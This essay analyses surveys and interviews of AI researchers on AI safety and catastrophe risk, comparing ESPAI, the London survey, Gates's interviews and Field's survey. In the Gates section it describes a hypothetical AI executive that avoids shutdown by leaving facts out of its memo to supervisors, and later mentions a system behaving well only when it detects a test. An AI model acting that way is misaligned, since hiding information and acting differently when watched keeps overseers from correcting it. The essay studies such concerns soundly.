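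Nearly all of the rise came between 2016 and 2022, when the share grew by about 20 percentage points. Allowing for the small samples, the true change among people like the respondents was probably between 10 and 30 points. The two-point changes since then are small enough to be chance. This timing is surprising, because support for safety research barely moved between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, when ChatGPT came out, two widely publicised open letters on AI safety appeared and governments started to discuss regulation.

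Zhang and colleagues caution that the rise from 47% in 2016 to their 68% may come from the difference in definitions. ESPAI's definition covers any research whose main aim is to reduce risk, such as making algorithms easier for humans to interpret, studying long-term existential risks, formal verification (proving mathematically that a program meets its specification) and policy research on how to maximise the public benefits of AI. Zhang and colleagues rewrote it after consulting safety researchers, to describe work that makes AI systems more robust, easier to trust and more likely to do what their operators intend. Their version is probably easier to support, because almost any engineer wants a system like that and the wording doesn't exclude work that also improves capabilities.

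But AI Impacts went back to the original definition in 2022 and also got 68%. The figure therefore rose between 2016 and 2022 with the same definition, the same examples and authors from the same two conferences. The new definition may still have affected when the rise appeared, because we can't tell from these surveys whether opinion had already changed by 2019 or changed more slowly, with the friendlier definition raising the 2019 figure to near the 2022 level.

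The rise came before the 2023 survey widened its sampling frame, so the wider frame cannot explain it. Nonresponse could, since the response rate fell between 2016 and 2022, but the bias would have had to change a lot. Among respondents, the ratio of people who wanted more safety research to everyone else went from 47:53 to 68:32, a 2.4-fold increase. If opinion in the field stayed the same, supporters' willingness to answer, relative to everyone else's, must have grown by the same factor. For example, if both groups were equally likely to answer in 2016, supporters would have had to be 2.4 times as likely as others by 2022. Using 49% instead of 47% for 2016 lowers the factor to 2.2. A smaller change in bias could account for a few of the 20 points, but hardly for most of them.

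The remaining explanation is that opinion among conference authors really did change, though individual researchers may not have changed their minds. Most of the 2021 authors were not among the 2015 authors. The published shares are not enough to tell whether the change came from newcomers who took safety more seriously or from existing authors changing their views.

The question is also relative to how much society prioritises safety research "currently", which has changed over time. If researchers had a fixed amount of safety research in mind, the share who want more should fall as the field grows. If the share stays around 70% instead, either researchers want more safety research than they used to, or they don't keep track of how much there is. The second explanation is quite plausible because most people answer the question in a few seconds.

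### How well do researchers know the subject?

In 2019, Zhang and colleagues asked their respondents how familiar they were with the concept of AI safety. Only 3% were "not familiar at all", meaning they were hearing of it for the first time. Another 15% were "very familiar", and most were somewhere in between. So most of the 68% who wanted more safety research had heard of the concept before the survey.

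The 15% is higher than one might expect, given that the questionnaire explained "very familiar" as having worked on the topic. But Zhang and colleagues' definition of safety includes work such as making an image classifier less sensitive to noise, so these researchers were not necessarily all working on the danger Russell describes. People who had worked on safety may also have been more willing to answer.

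In the same survey, respondents rated how important it was for technology companies and governments to manage certain issues carefully over the next ten years. Each person rated five issues, chosen at random from a list of 13, on a scale from 0 (not at all important) to 3 (very important). Researchers considered value alignment, which the questionnaire described as making sure that AI systems are "safe, trustworthy, and aligned with human values", significantly less important than the American public had in a survey a year earlier. They gave slightly more weight than the public to preventing failures of critical AI systems and to safe autonomous vehicles, and both were among their top five issues. Researchers seem to respond better to a failure they can picture than to a general statement about values, although the two sets of issues overlap a good deal.

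### Important, but not more valuable to work on

In 2016, 70% of respondents thought Russell's problem was at least moderately important, but only 8% thought it was more valuable to work on than other problems, and 63% thought it was less valuable. In 2023, more than half considered it at least very important, but Grace and colleagues again found that respondents did not generally consider it more valuable to work on today than other problems. These answers seem contradictory, or may reflect politeness about a problem respondents would rather not work on.

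The gap between the answers on importance and value is partly due to the answer scales. Most of the answers on importance are absolute, while those on value are comparative. A researcher who thinks AI has fifty very important problems, including this one, could consistently answer "very important" to the first question and "as valuable as other problems" to the second. The only comparative answer on the importance scale is the top one, "among the most important problems in the field". In 2016, 5% chose it, fewer than the 8% who thought the problem more valuable to work on, so the gap disappears if we look only at comparative answers.

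The 63% who thought the problem less valuable than others can also be reconciled with the answers on importance. In 2016, 61% considered the problem moderately important, unimportant or not real. If nearly all of them also considered it less valuable than other problems, as would be natural, they would make up almost all of the 63%. The totals don't show that people answered this way, but they are consistent with only a few respondents calling the problem important and still rating it less valuable. The 2023 figures are harder to reconcile because fewer people chose the lower answers on importance.

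Perceived intractability doesn't seem to explain well why researchers who accept that the problem is real would rather see people work on something else. In 2016, 63% of respondents rated the problem as less valuable to work on than other problems, but only 33% rated it as harder. At least 30% of respondents, nearly half of the 63%, must therefore have rated it less valuable without rating it harder. Between 2016 and 2022, respondents came to see the problem as both harder and more valuable to work on, although growing pessimism about solving it should have lowered its rated value. These difficulty ratings may be a poor measure of intractability, however, because many researchers like hard problems and are put off by having no idea how to begin, which is not quite what the question asks about.

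Respondents may instead think it is too early to work on the problem. The question is about the value of working on it "today", and the 2016 respondents gave HLMI an even chance of arriving by 2061, 45 years away. But if distance were the main reason for low ratings, the ratings should rise as the expected date gets closer, and they did not follow the date very well. Between 2016 and 2022 the expected date moved by only one year, to 2060, yet the ratings rose. By 2023 the expected date was 2047, and respondents still did not generally think the problem more valuable to work on than others. A better test would compare respondents who expect HLMI soon with those who expect it late, using the people who received both questions. The anonymised data from the 2022 and 2023 rounds are online.

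Researchers may also want the work done, but by somebody else. This would explain why 47% wanted society to prioritise safety research more in 2016 while only 8% thought Russell's problem more valuable to work on. But the two questions are about different things. A respondent may want more research on interpretability or policy, which are both on ESPAI's list of examples, and have no interest in Russell's problem. The value question also doesn't mention who would do the work, so respondents who take it literally can't use it to say that the problem is valuable but they don't want to work on it themselves. Interviewers who ask researchers directly whether they would work on alignment get better evidence on this.

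Researchers may also readily call safety research important because they give up nothing by saying so. The ratings that Zhang and colleagues collected support this suspicion. Almost all of their 13 issues averaged about 2.5 out of 3. The clear exception was competition between the United States and China, at 1.8, with hiring bias and unemployment slightly below the rest. People who rate problems one at a time, without having to divide a budget among them, tend to call nearly all of them important. The question about society's priorities has the same weakness, since a respondent can ask for more safety research without saying what there should be less of.

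Politeness can't fully explain respondents' agreement. Three in ten respondents in 2016 said that Russell's problem was unimportant or not real, so many people did not feel obliged to be polite. If politeness was about as strong in each round, it cannot explain the rise either. But it is a good reason to trust comparisons more than absolute ratings. Portfolio.hu reports that in the 2024 round, 83% of respondents thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46% and 43% for two scenarios about powerful AI systems with the wrong goals. These ratings measure concern rather than the value of research, but their order is consistent with researchers taking the alignment problem seriously while putting several other problems ahead of it.

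### Experience against survey results

These figures don't match the impression of some people who know the field well. In 2022 Dan Hendrycks, a machine learning researcher who works on safety, and Thomas Woodside wrote that the machine learning community holds safety in low regard. A reader objected that ESPAI respondents had called Russell's problem important, but noted that their answers dated from 2016.

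Woodside replied that the claim came mainly from Hendrycks's experience over the years. He thought surveys do not always convey how people feel about a research area or its researchers. He added that someone can agree that an argument points at an important problem without agreeing that people should be working now to avert an existential risk. He also pointed out that on the next question more than 60% had treated the problem as a low present concern. Hendrycks had started in machine learning at about the time of the survey, so his experience was more recent than its results, but Woodside did not want to speculate about what a new survey would show.

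He was right about the next question, although "less valuable than other problems" is a weaker statement than "a low concern". AI Impacts repeated ESPAI that summer, and respondents rated the problem as more important and more valuable to work on than in 2016. This is evidence against the idea that the field was dismissive and would stay that way.

Hendrycks could still be right about what he saw. He was describing how researchers treat safety work when they meet it in a review or a conference conversation, while ESPAI's questions are about the problem and how much research there should be. A researcher can consider a problem very important and still think most papers on it are bad. But one person's experience is a small, biased sample. Hendrycks would have heard from people whose opinions were strong enough to share, and a few contemptuous remarks are easier to remember than many colleagues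 who were mildly in favour and never said so.

Researchers may also misjudge how much their colleagues value safety research. If those who support it assume that their colleagues look down on it, they will keep quiet, and the field will seem more hostile than it is. A type of question already used in ESPAI could test this. In 2023, ESPAI respondents estimated how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when HLMI would exist. Grace and colleagues report that 44% answered not much, 46% a moderate amount and 10% a lot. Asking the same question about the importance of safety, and comparing these estimates with researchers' own views, would show whether researchers underestimate how many of their colleagues agree with them.

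## How likely do researchers think a catastrophe is, and why do surveys seem to disagree?

Two surveys from 2024 seem to disagree about how much researchers worry about an AI catastrophe. In December, about half of ESPAI's respondents put the chance of AI causing human extinction or something comparably bad at 10% or more. In the London survey that summer, about 3% named existential risk, the danger of such an outcome, as their biggest worry about AI. The two teams asked different questions, so their results conflict less than they seem to, though they can't be fully reconciled.

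### ESPAI's four questions

AI Impacts asks about catastrophe in two ways. Every respondent assumes that HLMI will exist at some point and divides 100% among five possible long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Each respondent also answers one of three more direct questions, assigned at random. The general question is how likely future advances in AI are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The second is how likely humans' inability to control advanced AI systems is to cause the same outcome. The third is the general question limited to the next 100 years.

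The October 2023 results come from Grace and colleagues, except for the mean answer to the general question, which comes from *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

| Question (2023) | Answers | Median | Mean | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI's long-run effect is extremely bad | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| AI causes extinction or similar (general) | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
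| Loss of control causes it | 661 | 10% | – | 51% |
| AI causes it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | – | 41% |

These answers are roughly, but not fully, consistent. Any catastrophe that follows from losing control of AI is also a catastrophe that AI caused, so the loss-of-control question should get lower probabilities than the general one. It got slightly higher ones, and its median was also higher in 2022. Different people answered the two questions, so chance could explain a gap of four percentage points, but respondents don't seem to have given the narrower event a lower probability. Perhaps a disaster is easier to imagine when the question names a cause. As expected, the time limit lowered the share who gave at least 10%, from 47% to 41%.

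The first row is stranger because its mean is only 9%, against 16.2% for the general question. Its question assumes that HLMI exists, which should make a catastrophe more likely, and "extremely bad" is at least as broad as extinction or disempowerment. The people who answered the general question were also a random subset of the same respondents. The question format may explain the difference. People who have to divide 100% among five outcomes must take every point for the worst one away from the others, while people who see only the worst outcome can type 50% to mean "I have no idea".

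It is also unclear what outcome respondents had in mind. AI Impacts chose the broad wording to include futures that are effectively the end of humanity even if some people survive. It concedes that the answers don't show how much of the probability is for literal extinction, and that there is some evidence the share is low, since several respondents described other disasters in their comments. The data therefore don't support the simplification "researchers see a 5% risk of extinction", and "extinction or permanent loss of power" would be a more accurate description of the outcome.

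### Most of these respondents are optimists

In Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from HLMI were more likely than bad ones. Of these optimists, 48% also gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, and 59% of the pessimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good one. Among all respondents, 64% put some probability on both extremes.

Other surveys have found the same combination. In the London survey, 87% of researchers thought AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks, and 9% thought the risks were greater. O'Donovan and colleagues report that the largest group of AI scientists in Bao and colleagues' survey, 40.9%, saw both risks and benefits as high. In a 2023 poll of 216 computer science professors, 72% were somewhat or extremely optimistic about where AI will end up, and 17% were pessimistic.

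However, the median probability that researchers gave to an extremely good outcome fell from 20% in 2016 to 10% in 2022 and stayed there in 2023, while the median for an extremely bad outcome was 5% in all three rounds.

### Why the median doubled and the mean barely moved

Between October 2023 and December 2024, the median answer to the general question rose from 5% to 10%. Portfolio reports that the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. Whether researchers' estimate of the risk seems to have doubled or hardly changed therefore depends on which average is reported.

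The median is the middle answer when all the answers stand in order, and the mean is their sum divided by their number. Suppose eleven researchers give these probabilities, in per cent:

0, 1, 1, 5, 5, **5**, 10, 10, 20, 50, 70

The median is 5% and the mean is 16.1%. Now one of the researchers who said 5% changes her answer to 10%:

0, 1, 1, 5, 5, **10**, 10, 10, 20, 50, 70

The median is now 10%, while the mean has risen by less than half a point, to 16.5%. The median jumps because nobody answered 6%, 7%, 8% or 9%.

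ESPAI's real answers bunch in the same way. In 2023, the median answer to the general question was 5%, and 47% of respondents gave at least 10%, so at most 3% gave an answer between 5% and 10%. If about 40 more of the 1,321 respondents had said 10% instead of 5%, the median would have doubled, while the mean would have risen by about 0.15 percentage points.

The actual mean rose by 2.1 points, which is more than 40 people changing their answers would explain, but still a small change. It is easier to see in the share of respondents who gave at least 10%. Across the three direct questions, that share was about 47% in 2023 (weighting each question by its number of answers) and 51% in 2024, when 1,489 people answered. This rise is far short of a doubling, but it is somewhat larger than chance would usually produce if AI Impacts split the respondents among the questions in about the same way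 in both years.

The share of researchers who answer "at least 10%" can be very different from the share who answer "more than 10%", because so many answer exactly 10%. Grace and colleagues use both phrases for the same figures in their paper. "At least" must be correct, because if 51% had answered more than 10% to the loss-of-control question, the median would have been above 10% instead of exactly 10%.

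The opposite happened between 2022 and 2023, when the mean probability of an extremely bad outcome from HLMI fell from 14% to 9% and the share who gave it at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%, while the median stayed at 5%. This drop is too large to be chance. It came in the year of ChatGPT and the open letters on AI risk, when one might have expected a rise. Anyone who followed only the median would have missed the fall in 2023 and then seen a large rise in 2024.

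Neither number represents a shared opinion. In 2024, 26% of respondents to the direct questions put the chance at 25% or more. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, the commentator Richard Hanania cites a December 2024 survey, evidently the same one, in which at least a quarter of respondents answered 1% or less. The middle half therefore ranged from 1% to 25%. Hanania concludes that the field can't agree on anything. That is a fair reading of the probabilities, but more than 70% of the same respondents agreed that safety research should have a higher priority.

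### Other surveys that asked about likelihood

Other surveys give lower figures, partly because their questions differ. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues asked conference authors a question similar to the one about HLMI's long-run effects, and the median probability for "extremely bad" was 2%. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) notes the difference from the 5% median in AI Impacts' own 2016 and 2022 surveys. The difference may reflect the different group of respondents, but medians of small round numbers shift easily, and a modest number of people answering 1% or 2% instead of 5% would be enough to produce it.

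The NLP Community Metasurvey surveyed researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the part of AI that deals with human language. In 2022, 36% of its respondents agreed that decisions by AI systems could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war, and 64% disagreed. Grace and colleagues report that it had 327 respondents, out of a target population of 6,323.

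This result may conflict with ESPAI less than it seems to, because the questions were different. More people should think a catastrophe on the scale of nuclear war is possible than something even worse, such as extinction, yet most respondents in ESPAI's 2022 round gave the worse outcome at least a 5% chance. But the NLP researchers had to decide whether a catastrophe was "plausible", which has no fixed probability, and someone who thinks the chance is 5% may well tick "disagree". The statement also covers only decisions by AI systems this century, so it leaves out a terrorist who uses AI to design a virus. The closest ESPAI result comes from the 2023 question about the next 100 years, to which 41% answered 10% or more. If NLP researchers call something plausible when its chance is about one in ten, the two results nearly match, but nobody has checked whether they use the word that way.

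In 2022, Karger and colleagues asked superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasting, how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. Their median was 0.38%, compared with 3% for the AI experts in the same study. The experts' figure is fairly close to ESPAI's 5% for the next 100 years, especially since ESPAI also counts permanent disempowerment. ESPAI's respondents therefore seem fairly typical of AI experts and much more worried than superforecasters.

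ESPAI's respondents seem much less worried than people who seek out discussions of the subject. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the audience at a Harvard event gave a median answer in the 40–60% range when asked an adapted version of ESPAI's general question beforehand. The comparison is loose, because the audience had chosen to come and the question differed in a few ways. But if ESPAI had mainly attracted people like these, its median would probably be far above 5% or 10%.

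### What researchers name as their greatest worry

The London team left the subject open. It asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and received 3,718 answers in the respondents' own words. One researcher sorted a tenth of the answers into provisional categories, the team refined these, and the final scheme had 51. An answer could go into up to three of them. These are some of the results that O'Donovan and colleagues report:

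| Worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| malicious use | 10.6% |
| misuse | 9.9% |
| misinformation | 8.8% |
| impact on jobs | 7.1% |
| hype | 5.1% |
| bias | 4.5% |
| alignment and control | 4.0% |
| privacy | 4.0% |
| existential risk | 3.4% |
| advanced AI | 2.0% |
| safety (unspecified) | 1.6% |
| disempowerment | 1.0% |

The widely reported 3% covers only the row for existential risk, which ranked sixteenth. An answer about the "eventual disempowerment of humans" was counted in a different row, although ESPAI treats permanent disempowerment and extinction as one outcome. An answer about losing control of AI probably went into a third. The five rows on related fears (alignment and control, existential risk, advanced AI, safety, and disempowerment) add up to 12%. Because one answer could count in several rows, the share of researchers who named at least one of these fears is somewhere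 between 4% and 12%, which is still a small minority.

Researchers can think catastrophe has a considerable probability even if few of them name it as their biggest worry. Ana, the hypothetical researcher who puts the chance of catastrophe at 5%, also thinks it nearly certain that people will use AI to fake videos of politicians. Her parents have believed one of these videos, so she names misinformation as her biggest worry. If everyone in the field thought as she does, ESPAI would correctly report a median of 5%, and the London team would correctly report that nobody named existential risk.

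This explanation works well for respondents who gave 5% or 10%, but less well for the quarter of ESPAI's 2024 respondents who gave at least 25%. Someone who really believes humanity has a one in four chance of dying out or losing all power should find it hard to name a greater worry, yet at most 12% of the London respondents named anything of the kind. The populations differ, since the London list includes many people who only apply AI in other fields. Some respondents may also picture the catastrophe as centuries away, because ESPAI's general question has no time limit. But I doubt these two factors explain the whole difference.

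 Some of the high numbers are probably guesses that people made on the spot and do not live by.

ESPAI's own respondents also put extinction-like scenarios below other concerns. For seven of the eleven scenarios, these are the shares who saw reason for "substantial" or "extreme" concern over the next thirty years, from Grace and colleagues and Portfolio:

| Scenario | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| AI makes it easy to spread false information | 86% | 83% |
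| AI systems manipulate public opinion on a large scale | 79% | 77% |
| dangerous groups make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses | 73% | 69–72% |
| authoritarian rulers control their populations | 73% | 69–72% |
| AI worsens economic inequality | 71% | 69–72% |
| powerful AI with badly set goals (two scenarios) | – | 46% and 43% |

The order is close to the London team's, with deliberate abuse and false information at the top and machines with the wrong goals well below. Researchers in both surveys therefore worry most about similar problems. The levels of concern differ because ESPAI respondents could call all eleven scenarios extremely concerning, while the London team's respondents had to choose. The results appear to conflict only when someone compares ESPAI's probabilities with the London team's first worries.

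### How far wording can move an answer

The largest known effect of wording in ESPAI is on dates. In December 2024, respondents gave an even chance of HLMI by 2042, but those who estimated when every occupation could be fully automated gave an even chance by 2098. HLMI covers every task and occupations consist of tasks, so full automation should be possible by the time HLMI arrives, or soon afterwards. The two answers were 56 years apart, down from 69 in 2023.

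*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* suggests that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability. That would explain a long delay, but AI Impacts told respondents to both questions to think about feasibility and ignore adoption. Grace and colleagues say they don't know the reason, but they point to two differences between the questions. First, only the HLMI question included the assumption that science continues without major disruption. Second, before giving a date for all occupations, respondents estimated dates for truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then thought of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just thought about automating a midwife's work, for example, will probably give a later date than someone thinking about "tasks" in general.

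AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* finds that the HLMI forecasts, which give the earlier date, have been reported far more widely than those for full automation. It combines the two into a single estimate.

The extinction answers are fairly stable by comparison. The three direct versions of the question and the question on HLMI's effects all had medians of 5% or 10%. This comparison slightly overstates their stability, because the direct versions use mostly the same words and AI Impacts has not tried a radically different one.

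### The dispute over ESPAI's questions

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the AAAI, declined to take part in the 2023 round after reading the questions. He told Scientific American that many of them are written from the perspective of people who expect doom, and that some require respondents to assume HLMI will be built, which not every researcher accepts. He thought almost any answer to those questions could support an alarming conclusion. He also doubted that most respondents analyze the risk carefully before giving a number.

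His point about HLMI applies to the question on its long-run effects, but not to the three direct questions, which don't ask respondents to assume that HLMI will exist. The direct questions produced the higher probabilities, so the assumption can't be inflating the results. He is partly right that almost any answer could sound alarming, because a probability can't be below zero and even a 1% chance of extinction sounds terrible. But respondents could have answered 0%, and if most had, the median would have been 0%.

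Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and later regretted it. He objects that it invites speculation about extinction without specifying how it would happen, what the AI could do or when. AI Impacts' variants of the question allow a rough test of whether this vagueness raised the answers. The version that named a mechanism, loss of control, did not get lower answers, and adding a deadline of 100 years lowered the share of respondents who gave at least 10% by only six percentage points. The vagueness probably did not inflate the estimates much, but it makes them harder to use, because a policymaker who learns that researchers see a 10% risk still doesn't know what to prevent.

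Van Erven also fears that talk of extinction distracts from more urgent problems. Grace answers that different concerns together give reason for care, and that at least one survey should measure whether researchers take existential risk seriously. AI Impacts adds that half of the respondents rated everyday risks such as misinformation and inequality before the survey mentioned extinction. Any distraction comes more from what journalists chose to report than from the questionnaire.

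O'Donovan and colleagues make the more basic objection that asking for a probability hides how uncertain and varied researchers' opinions are, and leaves no room for people who would describe the risks in other terms. AI Impacts agrees that the forecasts are unreliable and that people should treat them as rough estimates. But it argues that governments act on expectations about the future whether or not anyone supplies numbers, and that even rough guesses disprove the claim that nobody who works in AI is worried. These are good reasons to ask the question, but they don't justify treating the difference between 5% and 10% as a meaningful finding.

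Many people have no practice with very small probabilities, and may type 5% when they mean something like one in a million. This possibility is more worrying than the problems these critics raise. Karger and colleagues found that college graduates gave estimates of existential risk from AI nearly a million times lower when they were shown examples of rare events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and asked to answer in the form "1 in X". AI Impacts replies that someone with a tiny probability in mind would more naturally type 0% or 1%, and that respondents who had thought a lot about the subject gave answers similar to or somewhat higher than those of the rest. Both points are reasonable, and machine learning researchers are more used to probabilities than most people. But AI Impacts could easily test the objection by giving a random half of the next round's respondents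 the lightning example and the "1 in X" format.

### Is asking for one worry any fairer?

The London question looks more neutral because it doesn't mention extinction or suggest an answer. But people could name only one worry, and the team sorted their answers into 51 categories, so nearly every category was bound to be small. The shares in the full table add up to about 137%, because some answers went into several categories, so the average category got 2.7%. Existential risk was slightly above average, at 3.4%.

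O'Donovan and colleagues nevertheless call the 3% a corrective to AI safety's focus on long-term, speculative risks, and take it as a sign that researchers see AI as a "normal technology". The same reasoning would imply that researchers hardly care about privacy (4.0%), inequality (3.8%) or the environment (1.3%). But when the same respondents could tick as many harms as they liked from a list, the use of people's data without consent was among the three they chose most often, which shows that many researchers can share a worry that very few put first.

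Saeri and colleagues' panel of mixed experts produced a similar result, although its members could name three of 24 concerns. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that the most popular choice, weapons and cyberattacks, got only 26.8%. Dangerous capabilities got 21.6%, although the panel thought they were more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030 even with cost-effective countermeasures in place.

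Dietterich's complaint that almost any answer would support the same conclusion therefore also applies to the London question, but in the opposite direction. People will rarely name an unlikely disaster as their first worry, however seriously they take it. The London result is good evidence that most researchers don't think of extinction first when they think about the harm AI might do, and ESPAI's concern ratings support this. We can learn almost nothing from the London result about how likely they think extinction is. To learn how the two are related, surveyors would have to ask the same researchers for both a probability and a first worry, then look at the first worries of those who answer 25% or more.

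## What reasons do researchers give for concern or doubt?

If one researcher puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% and another at 25%, the percentages don't show whether they disagree about when advanced AI will arrive, how it will behave or who will deal with the problem. In February and March 2022, Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford, interviewed 97 researchers about the reasons for their views. Severin Field later surveyed 111 people, probably in 2024, using statements based on the objections Gates had heard.

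### How Gates ran the interviews

According to the project's website, *Interviews*, Gates chose 92 of the 97 interviewees at random from the 2021 submissions to NeurIPS and ICML. The other five were outside recommendations. Gates later explained that the invitation looked like any academic request, offered payment and did not mention AI safety. Gates recalled that usually fewer than 5% of the conference authors responded, which biased the sample towards "friendly, sociable people" who had time to talk or wanted the money. ESPAI's lowest response rate was about twice that. Of the 97 interviewees, 38 were PhD students, 57 worked in the United States and four worked in China.

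The conversations lasted 40 to 60 minutes. Gates first asked about the researcher's own work, then about the greatest benefits and risks of AI and what the world might look like in 50 years or more. After that, Gates brought up artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely defined as systems that could replace people in every current job, and asked whether and when it would exist before presenting two arguments for concern.

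The first was the alignment problem. In Gates's example, a company makes an AI its chief executive and tells it to maximise profit without exploiting people, running out of money or causing side effects, but nobody knows how to express these goals mathematically. Gates asked the researcher about the claim that highly intelligent systems will fail to optimise exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous.

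The second argument is Russell's point that almost any goal gives a machine a reason to keep itself running, which safety researchers call instrumental convergence. Suppose the same AI detects that its plans fail when people shut it down. If it needs their approval and they want a one-page memo, it can leave out whatever might make them refuse.

An assistant then read the transcripts and tagged the answers, with some help and occasional corrections from Gates. Nobody checked all the tags, and the assistant could see everything else an interviewee had said. Anyone who called an argument valid at any point counted as accepting it, even if they also called it invalid.

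| Argument | Answered | Valid at some point | Invalid at some point | Said both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systems will not do exactly what designers intend | 95 | 55 (58%) | 58 | at least 18 |
| Systems will resist shutdown or limits | 91 | 55 (60%) | 51 | at least 15 |

The results depend heavily on that rule. If people who said both had been counted as rejecting the argument, at most 39% would have accepted the alignment problem and at most 44% the argument about shutdown. Many interviewees were probably thinking aloud about something new to them, since 76% had heard of AI safety but only 41% of AI alignment.

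### Who would work on it?

ESPAI respondents tend to call the alignment problem important without rating it as more valuable to work on than other problems. Gates asked researchers directly whether they would work on it. Of the 55 who answered, 13 were potentially interested and three already did such work. Almost all of the 13 said they would first need more knowledge, a more specific research question or some incentive. Those who weren't interested said it was not their problem, they would want to see examples in current systems, or they were too far from the forefront of such research to be a good fit.

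Among the 50 people who answered both questions, those who accepted the alignment argument were about as likely as the rest to be interested in alignment or already working on it (32% compared with 31%). But Gates tended not to ask about interest in alignment when people had rejected the arguments or thought AGI would never exist, to avoid frustrating them. About two-thirds of those who did not accept the alignment argument have no recorded answer, and the rest of them were probably more open-minded. If nobody without an answer was interested, 16% of all interviewees were interested in alignment or already working on it.

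Expectations about AGI were a better predictor of interest in alignment research. In *Predicting research interest in AI alignment*, Gates describes believing that AGI will happen as roughly a prerequisite for concern, and finds more interest among people who expect it sooner. The three interviewees who already worked on alignment all expected AGI within 50 years. None of those who ruled out AGI were interested, although only about five of them answered. Among researchers who had heard of AI safety, 37% were interested, compared with 10% of those who hadn't. Gates suspects that many interviewees thought the question about interest was asking whether they were free to take on an alignment project close to their current research. A "no" may therefore mean only that the topic didn't fit their work.

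Gates also found that researchers at higher-ranked universities were more likely to accept both arguments, with a correlation of 0.37 among 67 people. This could be chance, because the analysis compared more than 350 pairs of characteristics and answers, and about 18 would look statistically significant by chance alone. Seventeen pairs were significant in one version of the analysis, and 26 were in another that classified research fields differently.

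### Field's survey

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) is based on a survey emailed to 1,090 people, about 10% of whom answered. Most of those invited had written NeurIPS papers. Field also contacted about 100 doctoral students, about 20 LinkedIn contacts, and safety researchers from the Cambridge fellowship that funded the survey. Of the respondents, 66.3% were academics, 16.3% worked in industry and 9.3% worked on AI safety. These percentages correspond to whole numbers of people only if they are based on 86 respondents rather than all 111, so about eight were safety researchers.

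Field used a language model to extract the main objections from 42 of Gates's interviews and turned the most common ones into nine statements. AGI here means AI that does scientific and technical research better than the best human scientists. The last three columns give each group's average on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Agree | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
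|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Some AIs may have a welfare that we should care about | 57% | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
| Existing machine learning methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Catastrophic risks are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
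| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Field finds that the answers form two clusters, which the paper calls "AI as a controllable tool" and "AI as an uncontrollable agent". People in the first cluster tend to think that future AIs will be tools without goals, that we can always turn them off, and that catastrophic risks are overstated. They would also like AGI sooner and know less about safety research. People in the second cluster expect AIs to develop drives of their own, think researchers should be concerned, and know more of the safety literature.

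The clusters describe which beliefs tend to go together, and many respondents don't belong clearly to either. Since 77% agreed that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that these risks are overstated, at least 20% must have agreed with both. That is reasonable, because a risk can deserve attention even if some people exaggerate it. In addition, six of the nine academic averages are within 0.4 points of the middle of the scale.

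### Reasons for doubt

Some researchers think advanced AI is too far off to matter. One of Field's respondents wrote, "The current approach does not lead to general AI at all!" Gates's interviewees who thought AGI would never exist most often said they could not see it coming from current progress. Of the 73 who said at some point that it would happen, only 32% gave a date within 50 years. These views may have changed considerably, because Gates held the interviews about nine months before ChatGPT came out and used GPT-3 as the example of recent progress. Some views changed during the interviews, and nine of the 30 people who said at some point that AGI would not happen also estimated when it might. Even if AGI is distant, it may not be too early to start safety work, since that also depends on how long the work will take.

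Others expect systems to stay controllable. The interviewees who rejected the argument about shutdown mostly said that developers would not give a system a goal that leads to such behaviour, or that humans or other AIs would supervise it. One of Field's respondents argued that language models have no motivations or objectives of their own. The argument about shutdown requires only that a system has a goal and plans ahead, so the disagreement is about whether future systems will do both. A researcher thinking of GPT-3, which only continued text, had little reason to expect this. Supervision is a stronger objection, but in the example of the AI chief executive, the supervisors see only what the AI puts in the memo.

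Many researchers accept that there is a problem but expect ordinary engineering to solve it. They told Gates that alignment would improve in the normal course of development, or that developers would test systems and add safeguards before releasing them. Some said that perfect alignment is unnecessary, or that humans have alignment problems too. A few people who know the subject very well are also optimistic. The Alignment Newsletter's *Why AI risk might be solved without additional intervention from longtermists* summarises four conversations with such optimists, including its author, who thinks machine learning researchers "will actually solve the problems" instead of applying a patch that fails as systems grow. That is plausible if the failures appear early, while they are still small, but less convincing if a system behaves well whenever it can detect a test.

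Finally, some researchers are more worried about other problems. In Gates's interviews, 17 people said misuse worried them more than misaligned AGI, and 11 said AGI was less dangerous than other large-scale risks. One of Field's respondents considered "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways" the most pressing current risk. Another pointed to slow damage to society, such as fake news and growing inequality. Much like the London survey's respondents, these researchers are ranking risks, which they can do without finding fault in the alignment argument.

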